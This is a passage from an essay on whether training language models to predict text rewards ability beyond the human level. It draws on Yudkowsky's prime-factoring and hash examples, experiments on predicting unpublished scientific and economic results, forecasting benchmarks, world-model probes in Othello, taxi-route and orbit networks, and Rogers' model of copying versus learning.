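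Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the context makes it obvious, as if an English speaker asked "have chewing gum?" About a fifth of 904,996 lines of television subtitles had a missing pronoun. The highest possible accuracy at identifying the pronoun was calculated to be about 93% across all the lines, or roughly two thirds for the lines where it was missing. Always guessing "I" for a missing pronoun was right for 85% of all lines, and the six models tested, with up to 14 billion weights, did little better. Three of them had also trained on images, but that didn't help because their input didn't include the scene on screen.

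However, the models received each line separately, and Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context. A model that receives the whole script has some of that context and could do better. The amount of missing context therefore depends partly on how much of the text the model receives.

Given the calf note, a model can work out why a long flight matters. It can also infer from the word "thrombosis" that the scan probably showed a vein that would not flatten, and learn some medicine by doing so. But when a new note stops at "Diagnosis:", the model has no such word to reason back from, so extra thinking can at most improve its estimate of how common clots are among such patients.

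## The objection that predicting text is harder than writing it

The doctor already had the scan on the screen when typing "deep vein thrombosis", so choosing the words took no further inference. A language model that reaches the same point in the note has to estimate what the scan showed. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses asymmetries like this one in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to argue that a predictor often faces work that the writer never had to do.

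### What the writer knew

The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list picked the primes and multiplied them, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A predictor sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line.

Hashes work the same way. A hash function turns any text into a short string of random-looking characters, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. Someone writing a page that gives a hash and then the original text needs only one quick calculation. If the original was eight random lowercase letters, the predictor faces 209 billion candidates and loses about 38 bits unless it can hash them and check for a match. The difficulty runs in only one direction, as with the objects Bennett calls cryptic. Someone who only had to produce a *realistic*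 page could choose the letters first and then hash them, but a predictor has to match the letters on the actual page.

In Yudkowsky's other, more ordinary examples, whoever wrote a results section ran the experiment and copied down the numbers, and a reporter found out what happened that day. Making a mistake also takes no skill, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character and reproduces every error without being error-prone herself.

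In his extreme example, a person who is asked for random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that gave "mongo" a probability of 20% would lose only 2.3 bits on it, and would have to be far more capable than the person who made it up. He adds that people spend hours writing text that a model has to predict immediately, and he cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the idea that predicting text means predicting the processes that cause it.

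These examples differ in what the predictor lacks. A product completely determines its prime factors, so a predictor that can't name them lacks computation. An invented word may not depend on anything in the context, in which case even an ideal predictor has some unavoidable loss. Results sections, news reports and the doctor's diagnosis fall in between, because the context narrows down the outcome without determining it. Training can reward better inference only where the context supports it.

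### A thousand bits for a prime

Suppose the product has 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, a common size for encryption keys, and each prime has 1,024 bits. About one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, so the number of candidates for the first prime, in bits, is

$$\log_2 \frac{2^{1023}}{710} \approx 1{,}014$$

A predictor that can't factor has to spread its probability over all these candidates, and so loses about 1,000 bits on the first prime. For comparison, a token that got a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. Once the first prime is on the page, the predictor can divide the product by it and get the second prime almost free. A predictor that *could* factor would lose at most one bit on the two primes together, for not knowing which comes first. (Cryptographers know how to recover a prime factor from the first half of its digits, so a predictor able to run that method would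 lose closer to 500 bits.)

The extra loss comes entirely from the order of the numbers. If the list gave the primes first, every predictor would lose about 1,000 bits on each prime, because nobody can guess a random prime. A predictor that could multiply would then lose nothing on the product. With the product first, even an ideal predictor loses about 2,000 bits on the product, and a predictor that can't factor loses about 1,000 more on the primes.

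The example helps to separate three claims that are easy to run together:

1. The training objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level.
2. A low loss requires that ability.
3. Trained models acquire it.

The list of primes is good evidence that the objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. No person can factor a well-chosen number of this size, and a model that could would save 1,000 bits on every line. But the loss is an average over the whole training set, so it can be low even if the model fails on every such line. Models also don't acquire every ability that would lower their loss. Yudkowsky writes that GPT obviously won't succeed with primes of any significant size.

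### Does a harder task make a different mind?

Yudkowsky goes further at the end of his essay, where he calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way people do, since their task is both different and harder.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the difficulty of predicting text has no ceiling at the human level, but he rejected this step. Human brains also predict sensory signals, and that task has no ceiling either. A friend of his helped analyse the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the combined results of an enormous number of particle collisions. In the limit, predicting a retina's signals is about as hard as predicting the internet. Predicting text almost perfectly is certainly harder than predicting those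 signals well enough to get by as a typical human, but this tells us little because it compares near-perfection at one task with ordinary competence at another.

He also argued that we can infer little from a system's objective about what it will do with limited resources. People who try to predict lottery numbers don't get better at it when the prize is larger. A predictor with limited computation would often predict a writer's systematic mistakes most efficiently by imitating the process behind them, and it would give up on the random ones. If so, limited computation pushes the predictor towards the writer's way of thinking, at least some of the time.

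Another commenter imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the message still wins a third of the time, which is not impressive.

Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering a narrower argument, that AIs trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text because they would never need to. He agreed that predicting text perfectly isn't harder than perfectly doing the tasks humans evolved to solve, and said he hadn't meant that it was. In a later exchange under the essay, he endorsed a reading on which predicting text perfectly is harder than predicting it as well as a human does, which is true of almost any task, including chess and calculating the digits of π.

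Kulveit still thought that the essay reaches a correct conclusion by an invalid step. The clarified version covers only what training rewards, which seems right, but it gives no reason to expect an alien way of thinking. As another reviewer observed, whether to expect one depends on whether the task is different, not on whether it is harder.

Daniel Reeves restated the argument in 2026, in AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, using an example he credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors see patients with a new disease that nobody understands, and record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A weak model predicts "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. Reeves argues that as a model gets more accurate, it eventually has to form a theory of the disease, even though the doctors never had one.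 He takes this to show that there is no clear ceiling on how capable such a model could become, but not that current models are smarter than people.

This example is a bigger problem for the amortization picture than the primes are. The doctors recorded observations but no explanation, so a model that learned to explain them would be doing inference that nobody had done before. A model could plausibly learn to do this, because a thousand case notes contain regularities that no single doctor could have noticed. But a model could also predict the notes fairly well from frequencies alone, as with the calf notes, and Reeves doesn't demonstrate his claim that further training leads from frequencies to a theory.

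### Accepting the loss

A defender of the amortization picture can accept the clarified argument and reply that a model does well to ignore such passages. If a training set of 15 trillion tokens contained a million lines with 2,048-bit products, which is a generous assumption, learning to factor would save a billion bits, or about 0.00007 bits per token. If the average loss is 3 bits per token, reducing the loss on the rest of the text by 0.01% would save 4.5 billion bits. These are round numbers for illustration, but they suggest why a network with limited capacity would learn grammar, facts and common forms of argument instead. A forward pass is also far too short to run any known method of factoring numbers this large.

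The reply is less convincing for results sections and news reports. These are common, so a model that could anticipate the outcomes they report would predict a lot of text better, and the context often contains clues. Researchers can test whether models do this by asking them about outcomes that were unpublished when the models were trained.

### Experiments with unpublished results

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts published in 2023. For each one, they wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a substantially different result, for instance by changing a decrease to an increase. The task was to pick the real abstract. The models didn't answer in words. Instead, the researchers computed the perplexity of both versions,

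$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. This is the ordinary prediction loss, averaged over the tokens and exponentiated.

Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%, and guessing would give 50%. The human score rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item. Memorization seems unlikely to explain the gap. The models did no better on abstracts from early in the year, which were more likely to appear in the training data as preprints. A small model that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without the test items, also beat the experts.

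The models did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences of each abstract that contained the results, so they must have been connecting the results to the background and methods. Yet models with 7 billion weights did about as well as larger ones, and an item's difficulty for models was only weakly correlated with its difficulty for people (0.15). Luo and colleagues suspect that the models combine many weak, noisy signals from across the literature, and add that step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help if this is true.

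*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. Reading direction matters a great deal for the list of primes, because someone who reads it backwards only has to multiply. If the link between methods and results were similarly one-way, direction should have mattered on BrainBench too. The finding fits the idea that the models rely on associations, which work equally well in both directions.

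BrainBench also has a weakness as a test of foresight. Scientists write abstracts after they know their results, and they tend to introduce the question that their finding answers, which can hint at the result. The human experts saw the same hints, so the comparison is fair, but the models might do worse at predicting results from a plan written before the experiment.

Economists often register a plan for a trial in advance, describing what they will do and measure. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave these plans to models without web access and compared their forecasts with results that became public after the models' training data ended. For the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 forecasts from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome.

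That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the effects were small and always predicting zero would also have come close. But Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, about 39% lower than the 0.035 from predicting the average effect in the other papers. Part of the remaining error was sampling noise in the trials, which no forecaster could have predicted. Forecasts tended to be better when the descriptions were longer, and the models gave wider ranges for the effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

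In an earlier study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters managed. People have written a great deal about their opinions and reactions, so the written record may be unusually helpful on this subject.

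### Patterns or reasoning

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested a test of where such ability comes from. A model first predicts how a news story ends, then predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending. If the written reasoning gives better answers, the model gets some of its ability by copying useful steps that people take.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to this one. The researchers had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, such as adding a second model and averaging the predictions. Five models then predicted how each change would affect the program's score, and the researchers compared these predictions with the actual effects. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and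 its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the real outcomes. For the weakest, Kimi K3, the figures were 69% and 13%. All five models underestimated large effects.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models but barely helped the two weaker ones. Opus 5.5 had a shared variance of 35% at its lowest reasoning setting and 49% at its highest, so it reached most of its accuracy with little reasoning. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so the helpful steps may not all have come from human text. The competitions were old and had public leaderboards, so the models may have learned from earlier discussions of them, even though nobody had run these particular changes on these programs before.

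Two other studies suggest that predicting research results depends heavily on exposure to recorded outcomes. Both tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights improved from 20% to 77% accuracy after training on past comparisons. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer before this training. Still, 77% is well above chance, and the extra training consisted of other people's results.

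Models do less well on *SciPredict* (2026), which covers experiments in the natural sciences. Human experts got about 20% of the questions right, and some models scored only slightly higher. The experts could judge which questions they were likely to get right. Their accuracy was 80% on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% on the ones they considered impossible to predict. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on BrainBench, but not on *SciPredict*.

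Together, these experiments suggest that the models succeed mainly by using recorded patterns, with some real inference in the strongest models. A model predicts the result of a new trial by applying a function fitted to thousands of earlier results, which nobody had combined in quite that way. It can't be retrieving the result, because none exists yet. The amortization picture is consistent with this if "reuse" includes combining many records to reach a conclusion that none of their writers reached.

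### Forecasting the news

Copying is easiest to detect in the example of news reports, because prediction markets publish probabilities for many events before they happen. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows some forecasters the current market price. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports that several models repeated that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market's number. It plainly reused answers that other people had worked out, and by doing so it topped the models' ranking on market questions.

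The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

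*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with the market prices instead. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

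Live contests have been more favorable to AI forecasters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the margin in summer 2026 was 0.26 points, far too small to be significant. An AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time that September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The same article describes an AI that bets only when it disagrees with the market and had gained 6% since June. That profit can't have come from copying the market price, but a few successful bettors among many are weak evidence of skill.

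Unlike a plain text predictor, these systems search current news, and many combine several models, so they can recover some of the information that a model predicting a news report lacks. There may also be little room to improve on human forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. If they are right, predicting such news rewards very little ability beyond the human level.

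Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one. Their usual method is to start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which works badly when the past is a poor guide. The failures could also be one large mistake, since advances in AI tend to come together. Human forecasters failed in the same way, so it is hard to blame the failures on learning from text.

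## The objection that good prediction needs a world model anyway

Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways, and doctors' notes cover only some of them. A model could learn a separate tendency for each combination in its training data, but the list would be enormous and still have gaps. An account of how blood flows and clots takes less space and also covers unrecorded combinations. So as contexts multiply, the most efficient way to reproduce people's conclusions may be to model what those conclusions are about. If so, imitating people and building a world model would be the same job, which is an objection to premise 5 of the amortization picture.

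### Sutskever and Sutton

In a 2023 interview, Patel asked Ilya Sutskever whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever thought it could. He said that a good enough network, if asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, could probably extrapolate the answer even if no such person existed. According to Metacast's transcript, he argued that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality" that led to the token. He thought that compressing the statistical regularities in text requires understanding what in the world produces them.

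In September 2025, Patel suggested to Richard Sutton that a system would have to build a world model to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text, and that language models seemed to have the best world models anyone had made. Sutton replied that mimicking what people say is "not really to build a model of the world at all". In his view, a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. An agent that acts can check its predictions against what happens, whereas training on the calf notes checks a model's predictions only against whether the doctor wrote "clot".

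Both men have also said things that support the other side. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

The training objective can't settle the matter. Brains learn by prediction too, as Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out, and nobody concludes from this that people lack a model of the world. Part of the dispute comes from the term "world model", which remains ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Some researchers use it for a representation of the current state of the world, and others for a way to predict what would happen after an action. Premise 5 needs the second sense, but the best-known experiment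 mainly concerns the first.

### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move has to trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs, so a reader has to work out the flips to know the colour of the disc on a given square.

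Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games, each a list of randomly chosen legal moves. The network never received the rules or a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, the researchers trained another network only on games that did not begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

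They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe's error rate in classifying squares as black, white or empty was 1.7%. For a network with random weights, the error rate was about 26%.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore adjusted the network's activity until the probe reported a board with one disc changed, then let the network finish its calculation. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

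A simple linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was wrong on more than 20% of squares, so the more complex probe might have been computing part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg resolved this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by showing that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a linear probe can easily read the board in those terms. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this against a demanding baseline, the board as it would look if no disc had ever flipped. The linear probe was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

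Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found the board layout in seven kinds of language model. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on games with different rules. In at least one pair of these games, a board-editing method fitted to one game worked about as well in the other.

The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* cites evidence that the network works out the board using rules such as "if B4 hasn't appeared before A4, then B4 is empty", which don't hold in every game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. A board assembled from many partial rules is still useful, but it may fail in games where the rules don't hold. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) adds that the editing experiments show a network using a map it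 already has, but give no evidence that it could make a new map of something else.

Still, these experiments refute the strongest reading of Sutton's claim, that a system trained only to continue sequences can't represent what the sequences are about.

### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, however it was trained.

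They describe the environment by its transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A goal can consist of several sub-goals in order, and its *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then someone who knows only which actions the agent picks for which goals can calculate estimates $\hat P$ with an error of at most

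$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. It can succeed either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in 50 pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open more than $k$ times. A competent robot presses blue when $k$ is small and switches to red when $k$ reaches 35, which is 70% of 50. We can therefore estimate how often the door opens from the robot's first button press at each value of $k$, even if it never pushes the door. For goals of depth 101 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.07.

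The theorem doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If pushing is the best way to open the door immediately, the robot should push whether this works 90% of the time or 20%, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of such probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals.

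The proof also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, that the agent observes everything relevant, and that every state is reachable from every other. The last condition fails wherever something irreversible can happen, such as a patient's death. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent observes only in part and to agents that act partly at random, provided in the latter case that $\delta$ is below one half. In practice the method may work on weaker agents than the theorem requires. In a simulated world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

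The exception for agents that look only one step ahead doesn't fit language models, even though the prediction loss scores one token at a time. The exception concerns choices, and a language model outputs probabilities, which contain more information. A model with accurate next-token probabilities has a predictive model of text, but we can't infer from either theorem how much it has learned about legs or doors. The main result is more relevant to the chatbots and agents that developers build from language models and use for long tasks. If such an agent could reliably achieve many different goals in some environment, it would have to contain a model of that environment, part of which might have come from text.

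The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or how many resources it took to acquire the model. It is therefore compatible with a version of premise 5 in which imitation is a way to acquire a world model with few resources.

### Good directions from a bad map

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A player can choose any column that isn't full, so a model that picks columns at random without tracking the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

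They propose a stricter standard. Let $L^W(q)$ be all the continuations that are possible from a state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ all those to which the model gives more than a negligible probability after a sequence $s$. The model has recovered the world if, for every $s$ that leads to $q$,

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

A model can fail by treating two routes to the same place differently, or by treating two different places alike.

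Vafa and colleagues tested this on taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The three sets of examples used shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and random walks. On new trips, 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. But a single random detour often caused that network to make errors.

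In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later looked inside these networks. The table combines some of their results with those of Vafa and colleagues. The second and third columns show scores from 0 to 1.

| Training routes | Same place, same continuations | Different places distinguished | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | Intersections reliably readable inside the network |
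|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

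For the random-walk network, the 2026 analysis overturns that conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate internal map of both intersections and streets. When they replaced the network's internal record of the taxi's position with a different location, the network usually produced the right next move from there for 94% of the intersections they could test. Its illegal moves came from errors in tracking the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and late in a long ride, far from the destination, the pattern for the current intersection can become so weak that another overrides it. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern throughout, the share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

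The networks trained on purposeful trips had poor internal maps. They had learned to track the direction of the destination, but they represented few of the intersections accurately. This was enough for ordinary trips.

Othello shows the same contrast. Li and colleagues trained one network on random games and another on championship games, in which experts were trying to win. Vafa and colleagues found that the championship network failed to recognize most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and broke down as soon as they forced unexpected moves. The random-games network passed both tests. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) similarly reports that a noughts and crosses model trained only on perfect play can't handle the positions that follow a random move.

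The amount of data may explain part of this. The championship network learned from about 112,000 games and the other network from 20 million. In Manhattan, too, the random walks outnumbered the purposeful trips. But Beckmann and colleagues consider the choice of training data the most important factor they found. This matters for text because people write with a purpose, so most text is closer to championship games and sensible taxi routes than to random moves.

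A test of general language models found a similar gap, though those models are now old. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and scored 0.21 out of 1 on this measure.

### Kepler without Newton

Does a network that learns to continue an ephemeris, a table of planetary positions, also find the law of gravitation? In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

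They then gave the network examples of a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet, and looked at how it generalized. By Newton's law, the force between a sun and a planet with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the network's answers and got a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

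In this setup a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by providing two of the forces from each test system, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

A smaller test used three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and 10 force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text contained plenty of physics. The models may have learned the law of gravitation but failed to recognize that it applied.

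Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found out why the orbit network had missed it. One reason was that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001, and it never learned their arrangement well enough to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on actual numbers, with some noise added to teach them to recover from small errors. These networks predicted orbits well, but when they could use the last 100 positions, they fitted an ellipse to those positions and continued it, as Kepler might have done, rather than working with forces.

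Newton's method needs only the last two positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$ and a sun of mass $M$ at the origin, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, a linear probe could read the force from its activity almost perfectly. With 100 positions the probe read the force less accurately, but could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly.

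The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions, because an estimate based on many positions is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument, since the network with the shallower account of planetary motion had the lower loss. But if something knocked the planet off course halfway through, the earlier positions would belong to a different ellipse and make that network's predictions worse. A network that calculated forces would need only two positions after the collision.

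A defender of the objection can reply that these networks learned only from orbits, and ellipses are enough to predict those. Text also describes cannonballs, tides and falling apples, and one law covers them all. The objection starts from this variety of contexts, most of which the orbit experiments removed.

### Observation and intervention

These cases suggest a distinction between a model that covers what people wrote about and one that also works when somebody does something new. For example, suppose doctors give a strong drug to the 20 sickest of 100 patients with clots, and 8 of those 20 die, as do 4 of the other 80 (the numbers are invented). A model trained on the doctors' notes learns that 40% of patients on the drug die, compared with 5% of the rest. It will predict new notes well as long as doctors keep choosing patients the same way.

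Now suppose the hospital wants to know what would happen if it stopped using the drug. Without the drug, 12 of the 20 sickest patients might have died, which would mean the drug saved four lives. Or only 4 might have died, which would mean it killed four people. The notes would be the same either way, and more notes of the same kind wouldn't show which is true. Richens and colleagues make a related distinction in their discussion of earlier work. An agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it may need to know this to cope with changes to the environment.

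However, medical writing also includes randomized trials, in which researchers randomly chose which patients received a drug. A model that has learned from a report of such a trial can answer the hospital's question. In the taxi data, a network could learn about a street only from trips that used it, whereas a book can include the map, an explanation of how the one-way streets work, and a warning about the bridge that closes in winter. Text contains the results of many interventions and general rules that people worked out from them. Sutton is right that a language model doesn't act and observe the consequences during training, but it learns from many people who did.

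Premise 5 therefore needs rewording, because it presents imitating people and building a world model as alternatives. The Othello network did both, and so did the language model that went from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single forward pass. The premise still holds as the claim that learning a world model from people who have already explored the world often takes less work than exploring it again. A model learned this way has gaps, because people mostly record sensible routes. Predicting what they wrote may reward a shortcut such as the ellipse more than the law behind it, and if nobody has tried an intervention or worked out a rule that covers it, the text contains no result for a model to reuse.

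## Where recorded answers run out

If people only copied old answers, they would eventually act on information that was no longer true. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, worked out how much copying a population can support. His model describes an imaginary animal called the snerdwump, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who relies on recorded answers.

### Learners and copiers

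The snerdwump's environment has two possible states, each with one right behaviour. The right behaviour adds $b$ to an animal's fitness, and the wrong one subtracts $b$. In each generation, the environment reshuffles with probability $u$, after which both states are equally likely. Learners lose $c$ in fitness by examining the environment, but they always get the behaviour right. Copiers avoid that loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation.

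Let $b$ be 10, $c$ be 4 and $u$ be 0.1. A learner gains 6, whatever the others do. A copier's average gain, $V$, depends on the share of copiers, $p$. The behaviour it copies was worth 10 if the previous owner was a learner, and $V$ on average if the previous owner was a copier. With probability 0.9, nothing has been reshuffled and the behaviour is worth the same now. Otherwise it is right half the time, so it is worth nothing on average. Therefore

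$$V = (1-u)\big[(1-p)\,b + pV\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{b\,(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}$$

A lone copier among learners gains 9, which is better than learning. If everybody copies, the gain is 0. Natural selection favors whichever group does better, so the share of copiers changes until both groups gain 6:

$$6 = 0.9\,\big[10(1-p) + 6p\big] = 9 - 3.6p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

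One snerdwump in six learns for itself, and the average gain is 6, the same as if none of them copied. Biologists call this Rogers' paradox. Making copying easier doesn't change the average, because fewer snerdwumps then learn for themselves, until copying no longer has an advantage. Easier learning helps everyone, and if $c$ fell to 2, the average gain would rise to 8.

An individual can therefore save a lot of effort by learning from other people's answers while the population as a whole gains nothing. Rogers lists several assumptions behind this result, and most of them don't hold for written culture. The animals in his model choose whom to copy at random, whereas people prefer to copy what seems to work. The animals never improve on a behaviour they have copied, so knowledge becomes outdated instead of accumulating. They also can't decide whether to copy based on how good the available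 information is.

Later theorists described a *critical* learner, which copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour fails. If all snerdwumps did this, and could check a behaviour without effort, they would investigate only in the 5% of generations when the environment had changed. Their average gain would be $10 - 0.05 \times 4 = 9.8$. Nearly all of the benefit of copying in this example depends on easy checking.

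Rogers also expected the value of copying to vary by subject. The food available to foragers may change too fast for tradition to be a good guide, while hunting techniques stay useful for a long time. Similarly, a language model's method for finding the slope of a line won't go out of date, but its knowledge of train times will.

### A tournament for copiers

In *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell, Boyd and colleagues describe a computer tournament in which entrants submitted strategies for simulated animals. The animals could try something new, watch others, or use a behaviour they already knew, and the payoffs of the behaviours changed over time. Strategies that relied heavily on copying did very well, even when trying something new took no more effort than watching. The animals tended to use the best behaviour they knew, so the behaviours others saw were already better than average.

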